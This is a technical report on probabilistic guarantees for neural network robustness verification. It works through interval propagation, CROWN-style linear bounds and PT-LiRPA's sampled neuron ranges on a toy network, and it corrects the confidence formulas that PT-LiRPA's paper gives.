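# Probabilistic guarantees for neural network verification: sampling, linear bounds and what the confidence level covers

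## What a verifier proves, and what a probabilistic certificate claims instead

Neural network verification means proving that a trained neural network behaves as specified on every input in a given set, whereas testing checks only the inputs that somebody tries. Much of the work concerns adversarial examples, which are images that differ imperceptibly from a correctly classified one but that the network puts in another class. Engineers also want such proofs for networks that advise or control machines, such as those that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. A full proof often requires too much computation, so some methods replace part of it with random sampling and attach a probability to the answer. The meaning of that probability varies considerably between methods.

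### The verification problem

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, and each neuron then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero. The set of inputs to check, called the perturbation region, usually contains every point within ε of a known input x₀ in each coordinate. For an image, every pixel may brighten or darken by up to ε, independently of the others.

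A classifier computes one score per class, and it classifies an input x correctly when the right class has the highest score. The margin is the difference between the right class's score and another class's score. An extra final layer can express the property being verified as a single output f, which is positive exactly when the property holds. The network is then robust on the region C if the minimum of f(x) over C is greater than zero.

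A toy network from Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, the work that introduced the method PT-LiRPA, makes this concrete. It has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons:

- a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)
- f = −2·ReLU(4a − 2b) + ReLU(2a + b)

At x₀ = (0, 1) the output is 6, so the property holds there. With ε = 2 the region is the square where x₁ runs from −2 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 3. The minimum of f on this square is −33, at (2, 1.5), so the network is not robust. The minimum lies on an edge of the square, at the point where the neuron b switches off, and the lowest value at any corner is −18.

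These kinks make the general problem hard. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function of its input, and a linear program finds the minimum in polynomial time. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this fact to show that the search for a violation is in NP, since one can guess one bit per neuron and then solve the linear program. But k neurons that can go either way allow up to 2ᵏ patterns, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the matching hardness proof for ReLU networks and observes that the problem reduces to linear programming if every activation is the identity. The hardness result is older, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) found flaws in the earlier proofs but no reason to doubt the claim. Finding a violation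 is NP-hard, and proving that none exists is coNP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this hardness holds even with one hidden layer and one output. All of these are worst-case results, and a large network may still be easy to verify on a small region where few neurons change state.

### Sound, complete, and the three answers

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it fails somewhere in the region. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Neither property implies the other. For example, a program that returns "unknown" on every problem is sound but incomplete. Many practical verifiers are also sound but incomplete because they use linear relaxation, which encloses each neuron that is nonlinear over the region between straight lines, and then bound the output of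 the resulting simpler network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that such conservative methods may fail to certify even when no harmful perturbation exists.

A verifier returns one of three answers. "Safe" means that it has proven the property, "unsafe" that it has found a counterexample, and "unknown" that it ran out of time or that its bounds were too loose to decide. Tools often print "unsat" for safe and "sat" for unsafe, because the usual file format describes a counterexample, and "sat" means that one exists. An unsafe answer is easier for an outsider to check, because it comes with an input that anyone can run through the network, while a safe answer is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it.

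The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020 on shared networks and properties, with a time limit for each instance. Its latest edition, in July 2026, had 3,618 instances (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Probabilistic methods are meant to help with instances that deterministic verifiers leave undecided. Marzari and colleagues ran the deterministic verifier α,β-CROWN on 24 instances from the competition's 2022 image benchmarks, all on a network for small images, with 200 seconds for each. The verifier, which also placed first in the 2026 competition, proved 15 instances safe and 3 unsafe, and left 6 unknown.

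### Four claims under one name

Researchers use "probabilistic verification" for at least four different claims. The claims differ in what is random, and therefore in what it means if someone later finds that a single input in the region violates the property.

| Claim | Content | What is random | Effect of one counterexample to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage guarantee | With confidence ψ, the bound holds on at least a fraction R of the region | The samples | None by itself; the fraction 1 − R allows for it |
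| Whole-region guarantee | With confidence ψ, the property holds at every point | The samples | The certificate is false |
| Bound on the violation probability | An input from a stated distribution satisfies the property with probability at least η | The input | None by itself, if η is below 1 |
| Guarantee for a randomized version | The randomized classifier keeps its prediction throughout a region | The noise inside the classifier, and the samples that estimate its effect | None; the claim concerns another classifier |

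PT-LiRPA comes with the first two claims. Its sampling step replaces the exact range of each neuron with the range seen on random inputs, and any error this causes affects the linear bound on f. Marzari and colleagues first prove that this bound holds, with confidence ψ, on at least a fraction R of the region, and label this theorem "weak probabilistic guarantees". They then widen the sampled ranges by an estimated error and claim that the resulting bound holds at every point with confidence at least 1 − 2mp, where m is the number of neurons and p is the error probability they allow at each end of a neuron's range.

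A simpler test shows how confidence differs from coverage. Suppose n inputs are drawn uniformly from the region and the network handles all of them correctly. If more than a fraction 1 − R of the region broke the property, the chance of this result would be below Rⁿ. For R = 0.999, this chance drops under 1% at n = 4,603, so 4,603 correct results support the claim "at least 99.9% of the region, with 99% confidence". More draws can improve either figure, but no finite number brings the coverage to 100%. In high dimensions, the uncovered fraction can include failures across a wide range of inputs. For example, if a network that takes 784-pixel images fails whenever every pixel lies in the upper half of its permitted range, the failures fill a fraction 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the region, roughly 10⁻²³⁶, and no feasible sample would include one. A guarantee for the whole region therefore also requires an assumption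 about how the network behaves between samples.

In the third claim, the input is random. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, assume that the perturbed input X follows a known distribution and bound the probability that the margin is positive. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, ask whether P(f(X) > 0) is at least η. They borrow two terms from deterministic verification, calling a method sound if it returns yes only when the inequality is true, and complete if it returns yes whenever the inequality is true. They classify their own method and *PROVEN* as analytical, meaning that these methods settle the inequality without statistical error. Sampling-based methods answer the same question with a stated confidence, which adds a probability over samples to the one over inputs. In the toy network above, an input drawn uniformly from the square violates the property with probability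 19/48, or about 40%. This probability is fixed by the network and the distribution, and can be computed exactly from the weights. When the distribution is uniform, the claim is closely related to a coverage guarantee, because the violation probability is the fraction of the region where the property fails.

The word "confidence" can mislead here. Weng and colleagues report results "with a confidence level of 99.99%", but this figure is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy input keeps its class, not a measure of sampling error. Marzari and colleagues compare their own 99% with a 99% for *PROVEN* and write that *PROVEN*'s guarantee holds for any input in the region. *PROVEN*'s main theorem does not support this reading. It bounds the probability of a positive margin, so a 99% bound allows up to 1% of noisy inputs to be misclassified.

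Randomized smoothing, the best-known source of the fourth claim, certifies a new classifier built from the base network. Cohen and colleagues define this smoothed classifier, g, as returning the class that the base network picks most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. They prove that g's prediction stays constant within a certain Euclidean distance of x, and that this distance grows with the share of noisy copies that fall in the top class. The guarantee covers every perturbation within that radius, "no matter its source" (*RRISE*, 2026). The certificate is probabilistic only because nobody can compute the top class's share exactly for a neural network. Users estimate it from noise samples instead, so *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) attaches a confidence of 1 − α to the class and the radius. Only a point within the radius where g changes its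 prediction would refute the certificate. An adversarial example for the base network does not refute it, because the certificate doesn't cover that network, and users must deploy g to get the guarantee.

### Confidence in a procedure and the truth of a certificate

Marzari and colleagues call their sampled neuron ranges "probabilistically sound". Ordinary soundness means that a verifier never falsely declares a network safe. Probabilistic soundness means that, if one repeated the procedure many times on the same network and region with fresh samples, it would issue a false certificate in at most a fraction 1 − ψ of the runs. This bound describes the procedure. For a fixed network and region, the minimum of f is either positive or not, so a particular certificate of robustness is either true or false.

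Statisticians make the same point about confidence intervals. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists as a common error the belief that a reported 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. That one interval either contains the value or does not, and the 95% describes how often such intervals would contain it over very many studies, if all the assumptions behind them are correct. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the error to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, finds versions of the error among statements that earlier studies had presented as correct.

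A verification procedure with 99% confidence may certify up to 1% of the unsafe regions it is given. If it is given a thousand regions that are all unsafe, it may certify ten of them, and all ten certificates will be false. How many of the issued certificates are true therefore depends on how many regions were safe to begin with, which the confidence level does not measure. The confidence level also applies only to a single run. If each run on an unsafe region has a 1% chance of producing a false certificate, a user who tries a hundred independent runs and keeps a favourable one will obtain a false certificate about 63% of the time.

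A stated ψ backed by a proof also differs from a general impression of reliability. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples a network's outputs, refines the extremes with numerical optimization and returns "unsat" if the range it has found excludes a violation. These answers are described in the report by Ladner and colleagues as "high-confidence but unsound", with no figure given for the confidence.

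### Why anyone would accept less than a proof

Marzari and colleagues point to two limits of formal verification. First, formal verifiers treat all violations alike, so a single adversarial input, perhaps a change to one pixel, makes a region unsafe just as a region full of failures would be. Second, the computation that formal methods need grows quickly with the size of the network. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no exact method had gone beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Tools have improved since, but the problem is still hard in the worst case. Weng and colleagues add that worst-case analysis may be too conservative when something is known about the perturbations, as with noise from data quantization, input preprocessing or the environment.

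The complaint about isolated bad inputs is a good reason to want a coverage guarantee or a bound on the violation probability, since both allow rare failures and limit how common they can be. It does not support a whole-region guarantee, which a single bad input makes false, just as it would a deterministic proof. The only argument for sampling there is that it takes less computation. Even when rare failures are allowed, much depends on who chooses the inputs. Sensor noise will hardly ever hit a failure that fills a billionth of the region, but an attacker who follows the network's gradients is looking for that failure and may well find it.

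Marzari and colleagues describe probabilistic and provable methods as "fundamentally different in nature" and offer theirs as a complement to proof, meant to give additional safety information on instances that are hard to verify. For the six image instances that α,β-CROWN left open, a probabilistic answer was the only one available. A certificate with a small chance of error is useful in such cases if that chance really is as small as stated.

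## How linear relaxation bounds a network's output

A sound verifier usually computes a lower bound on the minimum of f rather than the minimum itself, and answers "safe" if that bound is positive. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive. PT-LiRPA calculates its bounds in the same way as the leading deterministic verifiers but uses different neuron ranges. A neuron's range is the interval of values it takes before its activation function, over all inputs in the region.

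### Interval propagation

The simplest way to bound a network's output is interval propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. The lower limit of the sum uses the opposite limits. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

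The toy network has two inputs, x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3. The first two ReLUs take z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂ and output a = ReLU(z₁) and b = ReLU(z₂). The next two take y₁ = 4a − 2b and y₂ = 2a + b, and the network's output is f = −2·ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂). For these inputs, the ranges are as follows.

| Value | By intervals | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | [−5, 7] | [−5, 7] |
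| z₂ | [−10, 18] | [−10, 18] |
| y₁ | [−36, 28] | [−36, 22] |
| y₂ | [0, 32] | [0, 20] |
| f | [−56, 32] | [−33, 132/7] |

The exact maximum of f, 132/7 or about 18.86, lies at (6/7, 3). Marzari and colleagues print 18.89.

The first layer's ranges are exact because each of its neurons is a linear function of independent inputs. The bounds first become loose in the second layer, because interval propagation treats a and b as independent although both depend on the same two inputs. For y₁ to reach 28, a would have to be 7 while b is 0, but a is 7 only at the corner (2, 3), where b is 6 and y₁ is 16. The true maximum of y₁ is 22, at (2, 1.5). The output bound of −56 is loose for the same reason, since it would require y₁ = 28 and y₂ = 0 at once.

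These errors tend to build up with depth. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) concede that interval bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but show that a suitable training procedure can produce networks on which the bounds are tight. A verifier that must handle networks trained in other ways needs a method that gives tighter bounds.

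### Two lines around an unstable neuron

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on earlier ones. To do this it needs a linear description of every ReLU, and the neuron's range [l, u] determines which description is available. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and its output equals z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and its output is zero. Both descriptions are exact. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation, and two lines enclose it:

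- the upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l)
- the lower line, αz, for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph of ReLU. Since that graph bends upward, the line lies on or above it between those points. The gap is widest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). For y₁ this is 15.75 with the interval range and 13.66 with the exact range.

The lower line never exceeds ReLU, whatever l and u are. The upper line is valid only between l and u, because below l it is negative while ReLU is zero, and above u it rises more slowly than ReLU. A range that is too wide makes the upper line loose, while one that is too narrow can make it invalid or make an unstable neuron look permanently on or off.

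Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced the CROWN method in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. They set α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the lower line and ReLU, αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is linear in α and therefore smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. They also use chords and tangents to bound curved activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid.

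### The backward pass

Once every neuron has its lines, a backward pass combines them into a single linear function of the input. It starts from f written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, and then works toward the input:

1. Replace each ReLU with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. Either way, the sum cannot increase.
2. Write each neuron's value before activation as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect terms.
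3. Repeat until only the inputs remain.

The result is a vector g and a constant c such that f(x) ≥ g·x + c for every x in the region. The minimum of this linear function over the box is easy to find, because each coordinate can move to its worst end independently of the others. It equals

g·x₀ + c − ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|),

where d is the number of inputs. An upper bound on f comes from the same steps with the two lines exchanged.

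Linear relaxation can give tighter bounds than intervals because it collects terms in the second step. If *a* raises the output along one path and lowers it along another, the two effects partly cancel before the output is bounded.

The backward pass needs the neuron ranges in advance. Zhang and colleagues obtain them by starting from the first layer and running the backward pass on each neuron as if it were the output. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, this takes polynomial time, O(m²n³). Interval propagation can supply the ranges with less computation, and Marzari and colleagues use it in their example.

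### The toy network worked through

In the lower bound for f, y₁ has weight −2 and so takes its upper line. With the interval range [−36, 28], that line is 0.4375y₁ + 15.75. The other neuron, y₂, is never negative, so it passes through unchanged. The pass then runs:

- f ≥ −2(0.4375y₁ + 15.75) + y₂ = −0.875y₁ + y₂ − 31.5
- Substituting y₁ = 4a − 2b and y₂ = 2a + b gives f ≥ −1.5a + 2.75b − 31.5
- The weight of a is negative, so a takes its upper line, (7z₁ + 35)/12. The weight of b is positive, so b takes its lower line, which is zero when α = 0. This gives f ≥ −0.875z₁ − 35.875
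- Substituting z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ gives f ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875

At the centre (0, 1) the last expression equals −36.75. The absolute values of its coefficients sum to 2.625, and subtracting ε = 2 times that sum gives CROWN's lower bound of −42. This is tighter than the −56 from intervals but still 9 below the true minimum of −33. The corresponding pass for the upper bound gives f ≤ 0.405x₁ + 3.738x₂ + 12.262, which is at most 24.3 on the region, compared with 32 from intervals.

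Marzari and colleagues set α to 0 throughout "for simplicity", which gives a better bound in this example. The area rule would give α = 1 for z₂, whose range is [−10, 18]. With all else unchanged, the lower bound would then be −66, which is worse than the interval bound. The area rule gives the line that fits best over one neuron's range, but the output bound depends on how well the line fits where the whole expression is smallest.

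Most of the slack comes from the range of y₁. Using the exact range [−36, 22] instead of the interval range in the same pass, still with α = 0, raises the lower bound from −42 to about −34.55 and removes more than four fifths of the error. The upper bound does not change, because with α = 0 its line for y₁ is zero whatever the range.

### CROWN and its successors

CROWN is the backward pass with slopes fixed in advance by a simple rule. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes it as a greedy algorithm for a linear program that confines each unstable neuron to the triangle formed by the upper line and the lower lines with α = 0 and α = 1. Solving the program exactly gives tighter bounds, but linear-programming solvers are slow on large networks and hard to run in parallel on graphics processors.

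α-CROWN, from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treats each α as a free parameter and adjusts it by gradient steps to raise the lower bound. Since any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, the optimization can stop at any point without losing soundness. Each step costs a full backward pass, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes.

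β-CROWN, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, adds multipliers β that let the backward pass use the extra constraints that arise when branch and bound fixes a neuron as on or off.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which can use further linear constraints called cutting planes. These can link neurons in any layers, and they rule out combinations of values that the separate triangles allow.

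The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. It won the annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026).

The toy network is small enough to find the best α by hand. The table below gives the lower bound on f for three ranges of y₁, with α = 0 and with the best α for z₂.

| Range used for y₁ | α = 0 | Best α |
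|---|---|---|
| [−36, 28], from intervals | −42.00 | −40.69 |
| [−36, 24.5], from a backward pass on y₁ with its own best α | −37.83 | −36.75 |
| [−36, 22], exact | −34.55 | −33.65 |

Better slopes at the output improve the bound by 0.9 to 1.3, while using the exact range improves it by about 7. Slopes matter more when they also tighten the ranges, as in the middle row. Xu and colleagues show more generally that α-CROWN can beat a linear program whose neuron ranges are fixed beforehand, because it can improve the ranges and the output bound together. Here the linear program with interval ranges gives a bound of −40.69, and α-CROWN with jointly optimized ranges gives −36.75.

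Joint optimization can involve many variables, because bounding each neuron's range is a separate problem with its own set of slopes. Wang and colleagues calculate that the number of variables grows with the square of both the depth and the width of the network. They reduce it by making all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes.

Xu and colleagues also write that, for given ranges, the best α gives the same bound as the linear program, and Wang and colleagues state a similar result as a corollary. The two bounds match in the first two rows of the table but not in the third, where the linear program reaches the true minimum, −33. The triangle for y₁ ends at its upper limit, so the linear program excludes every point with y₁ above 22. The backward pass uses only one line per neuron and does not enforce that limit. The two methods can therefore differ when the ranges come from a source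 more precise than the relaxation.

### Tighter ranges, and what exact ones cost

No bound can prove the toy network robust at ε = 2, because it is not. At ε = 0.3 it is robust, with a minimum of 1.7 at (0.3, 0.7), and the choice of ranges decides whether the calculation shows this:

- Interval propagation alone gives a lower bound of −5.5.
- The backward pass with interval ranges, in which y₁ runs from −11.8 to 3.8, gives −1.93.
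- The backward pass with the exact range of y₁, from −9.4 to 1.4, gives 1.7, which is a proof.

Both first-layer neurons stay active throughout the smaller region, so y₁ is a linear function of the input there, and a single backward pass is enough to compute its exact range.

In general, narrowing a neuron's range lowers its upper line at every point that remains in the range. It may also show that the neuron is stable and needs no relaxation. Narrower ranges can therefore never worsen the linear program's output bound, since they only remove points from the set over which the program minimizes. Xu and colleagues likewise state that tighter neuron ranges give a tighter bound from the linear program.

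In the backward pass with fixed slopes, narrower intermediate ranges usually give tighter output bounds, but not always. In the toy network at ε = 2, widening the exact range of y₁ from [−36, 22] to [−40, 22] raises the lower bound from −34.55 to −34.26. The narrower range has a steeper upper line, which leaves a larger negative weight on a, so the next step loses more when it relaxes a. Exact ranges therefore give −34.55 in this pass with α = 0, but a sound calculation can give a higher lower bound.

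The slack that remains in practice varies greatly between networks. Wang and colleagues compare the share of images on which a method proves robustness with an upper limit they get by attacking the network. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons that classifies handwritten digits, CROWN proved 16.0% of images robust, against an upper limit of 84.2%. On a residual network for small colour photographs, the figures were 24.1% and 24.8%, so better bounds could have added at most 0.7 percentage points. These figures don't separate the effect of the ranges from that of the slopes.

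Exact ranges would be ideal, but finding them is as hard as the original problem. A neuron's upper limit is the maximum output of the smaller network that ends at that neuron, so computing it is itself a verification problem. This is easy in the first layer, where neurons are linear in the input, but NP-hard from the second layer on. A verifier that used exact ranges would have to solve up to two such problems per neuron before it could start to bound f.

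Exact calculation can still be worthwhile for small networks. A mixed-integer program represents each unstable ReLU exactly, using a 0-or-1 variable for whether the neuron is off or on. Marzari and colleagues used one to find the toy network's exact output range. For their small digit networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of their time budget using such programs to tighten the ranges of some neurons before starting branch and bound, and found that the tighter ranges helped. The approach does not scale to large networks because the number of on-off patterns grows exponentially.

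Deterministic verifiers therefore work with ranges wider than the true ones and use more computation to narrow them. Marzari and colleagues instead estimate the ranges from random inputs, which brings the toy network's lower bound to −34.4 with little computation. But a sampled range can omit values that the neuron takes, and outside the range the upper line may not be an upper bound on the neuron's output.

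## Sampled neuron ranges and the coverage guarantee

PT-LiRPA draws n inputs independently and uniformly from the perturbation region and runs them through the network. For each neuron, it records the smallest and largest pre-activation values, L and U. The backward pass then runs as before, with the sampled range [L, U] in place of a computed range. The sampled range always lies within the neuron's true range because L and U are values the neuron actually takes, whereas interval propagation produces a range that contains the true one.

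### The toy network with sampled ranges

Marzari and colleagues drew 10,000 inputs from the toy network's region at ε = 2 and found ranges close to the exact ones.

| Value | Exact | Seen in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | [−5, 7] | [−4.96, 6.97] |
| z₂ | [−10, 18] | [−9.91, 17.98] |
| y₁ | [−36, 22] | [−35.96, 21.9] |
| y₂ | [0, 20] | [0, 19.91] |
| f | [−33, 18.86] | [−32.82, 18.8] |

With the first four sampled ranges and α = 0, the backward pass gives f ≥ −1.20x₁ − 0.60x₂ − 30.2. The minimum of this linear bound on the square is −34.4, which is much better than CROWN's −42 with interval ranges and slightly above the −34.55 that the same pass gives with exact ranges.

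The bound of −34.4 is correct, since f never falls below −33, but two steps of its derivation are false. The upper line for y₁ joins (−35.96, 0) to (21.9, 21.9). At y₁ = 22, which the neuron reaches at the input (2, 1.5), the line gives 21.94, which is below the ReLU output of 22. The upper line for z₁ is also about 0.01 too low at z₁ = 7. Slack elsewhere in the relaxation compensates for both errors here. The linear function is about −33.5 at (2, 1.5), where f equals −33, and it stays below f on the whole square. The calculation doesn't guarantee this, so it doesn't prove the bound.

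### Which lines fail outside the sampled range

A sampled range can cause an error only at a neuron whose weight in the backward pass is negative. If the weight is positive, the pass replaces ReLU with z, zero or αz, all of which lie on or below ReLU even if the range is wrong.

A negative weight calls for a line above ReLU, and that line depends on the range:

| Neuron according to the samples | Line used | Where it fails | Size of the error |
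|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable (L < 0 < U) | s(z − L), with s = U/(U − L) | z > U | (1 − s)(z − U) |
| | | z < L | s(L − z) |
| Always on (L ≥ 0) | z | z < 0 | −z |
| Always off (U ≤ 0) | 0 | z > 0 | z |

The weight multiplies each error on its way to the output. For an unstable neuron, the error grows with the distance beyond the sampled range, at a rate below 1. Wrongly treating a neuron as stable can cause a larger error, because the pass then ignores a kink. If no sampled input switches a neuron on, the relaxation drops the neuron, however large its output may be on other inputs.

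Marzari and colleagues prove that the lines are valid for inputs on which every neuron stays inside its sampled range, which is all that a coverage guarantee needs. However, they give the wrong reason for one step, where they say the upper line is valid for an unstable neuron with z ≥ 0 because its slope U/(U − L) is at least 1. The slope is less than 1 whenever L is negative, and the line lies above ReLU for z ≥ 0 only because z ≤ U. The result still holds, but the error matters because a slope of at least 1 would make the line valid above U as well.

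### Tolerance limits for one neuron

How often a neuron leaves its sampled range is a question about tolerance limits, which the statistician Samuel Wilks studied in 1942. These limits are computed from a sample and contain at least a stated fraction of a population with a stated confidence. Here the population is the neuron's values on all inputs in the region, weighted by volume.

Suppose first that only the lower end matters. Take the fraction 1 − R of the region on which the neuron's values are lowest. If at least one sample falls in this part, then at most a fraction 1 − R of the region lies below the sampled minimum. All n samples miss it with probability Rⁿ. The minimum therefore has coverage R with confidence

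1 − Rⁿ.

For R = 0.95 and 95% confidence, this requires 59 samples.

A range has two ends, and both can miss something. Replace each sampled value by its rank in the population, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. If the neuron's values have a continuous distribution, the ranks are n independent uniform points, which cut the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps. The uncovered fraction is the first gap plus the last. Any two gaps have the same joint distribution as any other two, so this sum behaves like the first gap plus the second, which is simply the position of the second-lowest point. That point lies above 1 − R only if at most one of the n points falls below 1 − R, which has probability Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹. The confidence for the whole range is therefore

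1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ.

The same target of 95% coverage with 95% confidence now needs 93 samples. With 59 samples, the confidence that both ends together leave out at most 5% is only 80%. If the neuron takes one particular value on a positive share of the region, as y₂ does when both of its inputs are off, the formula gives only a lower bound on the confidence.

Marzari and colleagues use a formula for one end of an interval where they need one for both ends. Their Lemma 3.1 concerns the interval from the sampled minimum to the sampled maximum, but it gives the confidence as n∫xⁿ⁻¹dx from R to 1, which equals 1 − Rⁿ. The expression nxⁿ⁻¹ is the density of the largest of n uniform points, so the formula accounts for only one end. It appears in both the preprint and the version that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in December 2025. The error is easy to correct, but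 the correction requires moderately more samples. For 99.9% coverage with 99% confidence, one neuron needs 6,636 samples rather than 4,603.

Marzari and colleagues correctly stress that the result does not require knowing how a neuron's values are distributed. This makes the method easy to apply, since nobody knows that distribution for a deep network. The distribution of the inputs still matters, because R measures volume under uniform sampling. If the inputs seen in practice cluster in one part of the region, an uncovered 0.1% of the volume may contain far more than 0.1% of them.

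### From one neuron to the whole network

The linear bound on f is valid at an input if every neuron lies within its sampled range there. Marzari and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error among the m neurons. Each neuron may leave its range on at most a fraction (1 − R)/m of the region, and it must meet this limit with confidence ψ^(1/m). In the worst case the uncovered parts don't overlap, so together they fill at most 1 − R. If the samples for different neurons are independent, the confidences multiply to ψ. Substituting both values into the formula for one end gives the number of samples per neuron in their Proposition 3.2:

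n′ ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m).

Theorem 3.4 states that with m·n′ samples in total, PT-LiRPA's linear function lies below f on at least a fraction R of the region, with confidence ψ.

For the toy network, which has four neurons, R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99 require about 24,000 samples per neuron, or about 33,000 with the formula for two ends. Marzari and colleagues write that 10,000 samples are sufficient for these values, but by their formula 10,000 samples per neuron give a confidence of only 71%, or 26% with both ends counted. These are lower limits on the true confidence, since the argument assumes that the neurons fail on separate parts of the region. Even so, the theorem doesn't support the 99% stated for the example.

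The number of samples required grows slightly faster than the number of neurons. Marzari and colleagues use 350,000 samples in their experiments. Even if each neuron had that many samples of its own, the guaranteed coverage for a network with 2,048 neurons would be about 0.93 at 99% confidence, or 0.91 with the formula that accounts for both ends of each neuron's range.

One benchmark network in Marzari and colleagues' paper classifies small colour photographs under simulated changes in lighting and has about 45,000 neurons. With 350,000 samples per neuron, the uncovered fractions add up to more than 1, so Theorem 3.4 guarantees no coverage for this network. Coverage of 99% would take about 69 million samples per neuron, or roughly 3 trillion in total. The published results for this network rely on ranges widened by an extreme-value correction, not on the theorem, and Marzari and colleagues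 describe their choice of sample size as "inspired by" Wilks's formula.

### One sample for all neurons

Theorem 3.4 assumes a fresh set of inputs for each neuron, and Marzari and colleagues write that they sample independently for each one. But their pseudocode draws a single set of n inputs at the start, then loops over all layers and neurons, sorting the values that this set produces. The running time they give also fits a shared set, since it equals n passes through the whole network rather than n passes for every neuron. The pseudocode is the main evidence because *ProbVerNet*, the project's public code repository, still listed the PT-LiRPA code as "coming soon" in November 2025.

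If the neurons share samples, the proof no longer holds as written, because their errors are not independent and their confidences can't be multiplied. Adding the m failure probabilities instead bounds the overall probability of failure by −ln ψ. For ψ = 0.99, this bound is 1.005%, only slightly above the original 1%.

A shared sample allows a much stronger guarantee than separate samples. Suppose we draw one more input after the first n. By symmetry, each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to produce the highest value of a given neuron, so the new input exceeds the old maximum with probability at most 1/(n + 1). The same holds for the minimum. The ranges of m neurons have 2m endpoints, so the new input falls outside at least one range with probability at most 2m/(n + 1). This also bounds the average uncovered fraction. For 350,000 shared samples, the bound is 1.2% with 2,048 neurons and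 26% with 45,000.

The argument about gaps turns this average into a confidence statement. We set aside the sample with the highest value of the first neuron, then the remaining sample with the lowest, and repeat this for all m neurons. Each step cuts off part of the region, and the volume of that part is distributed like one gap between uniform points. The cuts lie on or inside the ends of the sampled ranges, so the ranges leave out at most the volume removed by the cuts, which is distributed like the total of 2m gaps. Coverage R therefore holds with at least the probability that 2m or more of n uniform points fall below 1 − R. With one neuron, this is the earlier formula for two ends.

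At 99% confidence, the coverage is 98.8% for 2,048 neurons and 74% for 45,000. So the pseudocode departs from the theorem's assumption, but a different proof gives its procedure a better guarantee than the theorem would.

### Sampling the output instead

The simple test from the beginning of the report already provides a coverage guarantee. If f is positive on all of 4,603 random inputs, we have 99% confidence that coverage is at least 99.9%. The test needs no relaxation, and the required number of inputs does not depend on the number of neurons. The table compares the coverage that each argument guarantees at 99% confidence.

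| Neurons | Samples | Theorem 3.4, samples per neuron | The same, both ends counted | One shared sample | Output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.76% | 99.67% | 99.84% | 99.95% |
| 2,048 | 350,000 | 92.8% | 91.2% | 98.8% | 99.999% |
| 45,000 | 350,000 | none | none | 74% | 99.999% |

PT-LiRPA cannot make up for this by certifying regions that the simple test misses. On each of the n shared samples, every neuron lies within its sampled range by construction, so every line is valid there and f is at least as large as the linear bound. If the minimum of that bound is positive, f is positive on all n samples. So whenever PT-LiRPA with uncorrected ranges certifies a region, the same samples also pass the simple test, which supports a higher coverage. The simple test can pass when PT-LiRPA fails, because a loose relaxation can give a negative bound even when every sampled output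 is positive.

Someone who wants the linear bound itself, not just the sign of f, can also test it directly by drawing 4,603 new inputs after the backward pass and checking that f(x) ≥ g·x + c at each one. If all of them pass, the bound holds on at least 99.9% of the region with 99% confidence. This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of neurons or on how g and c were computed. The inputs must be new because the ones used to set the ranges pass automatically.

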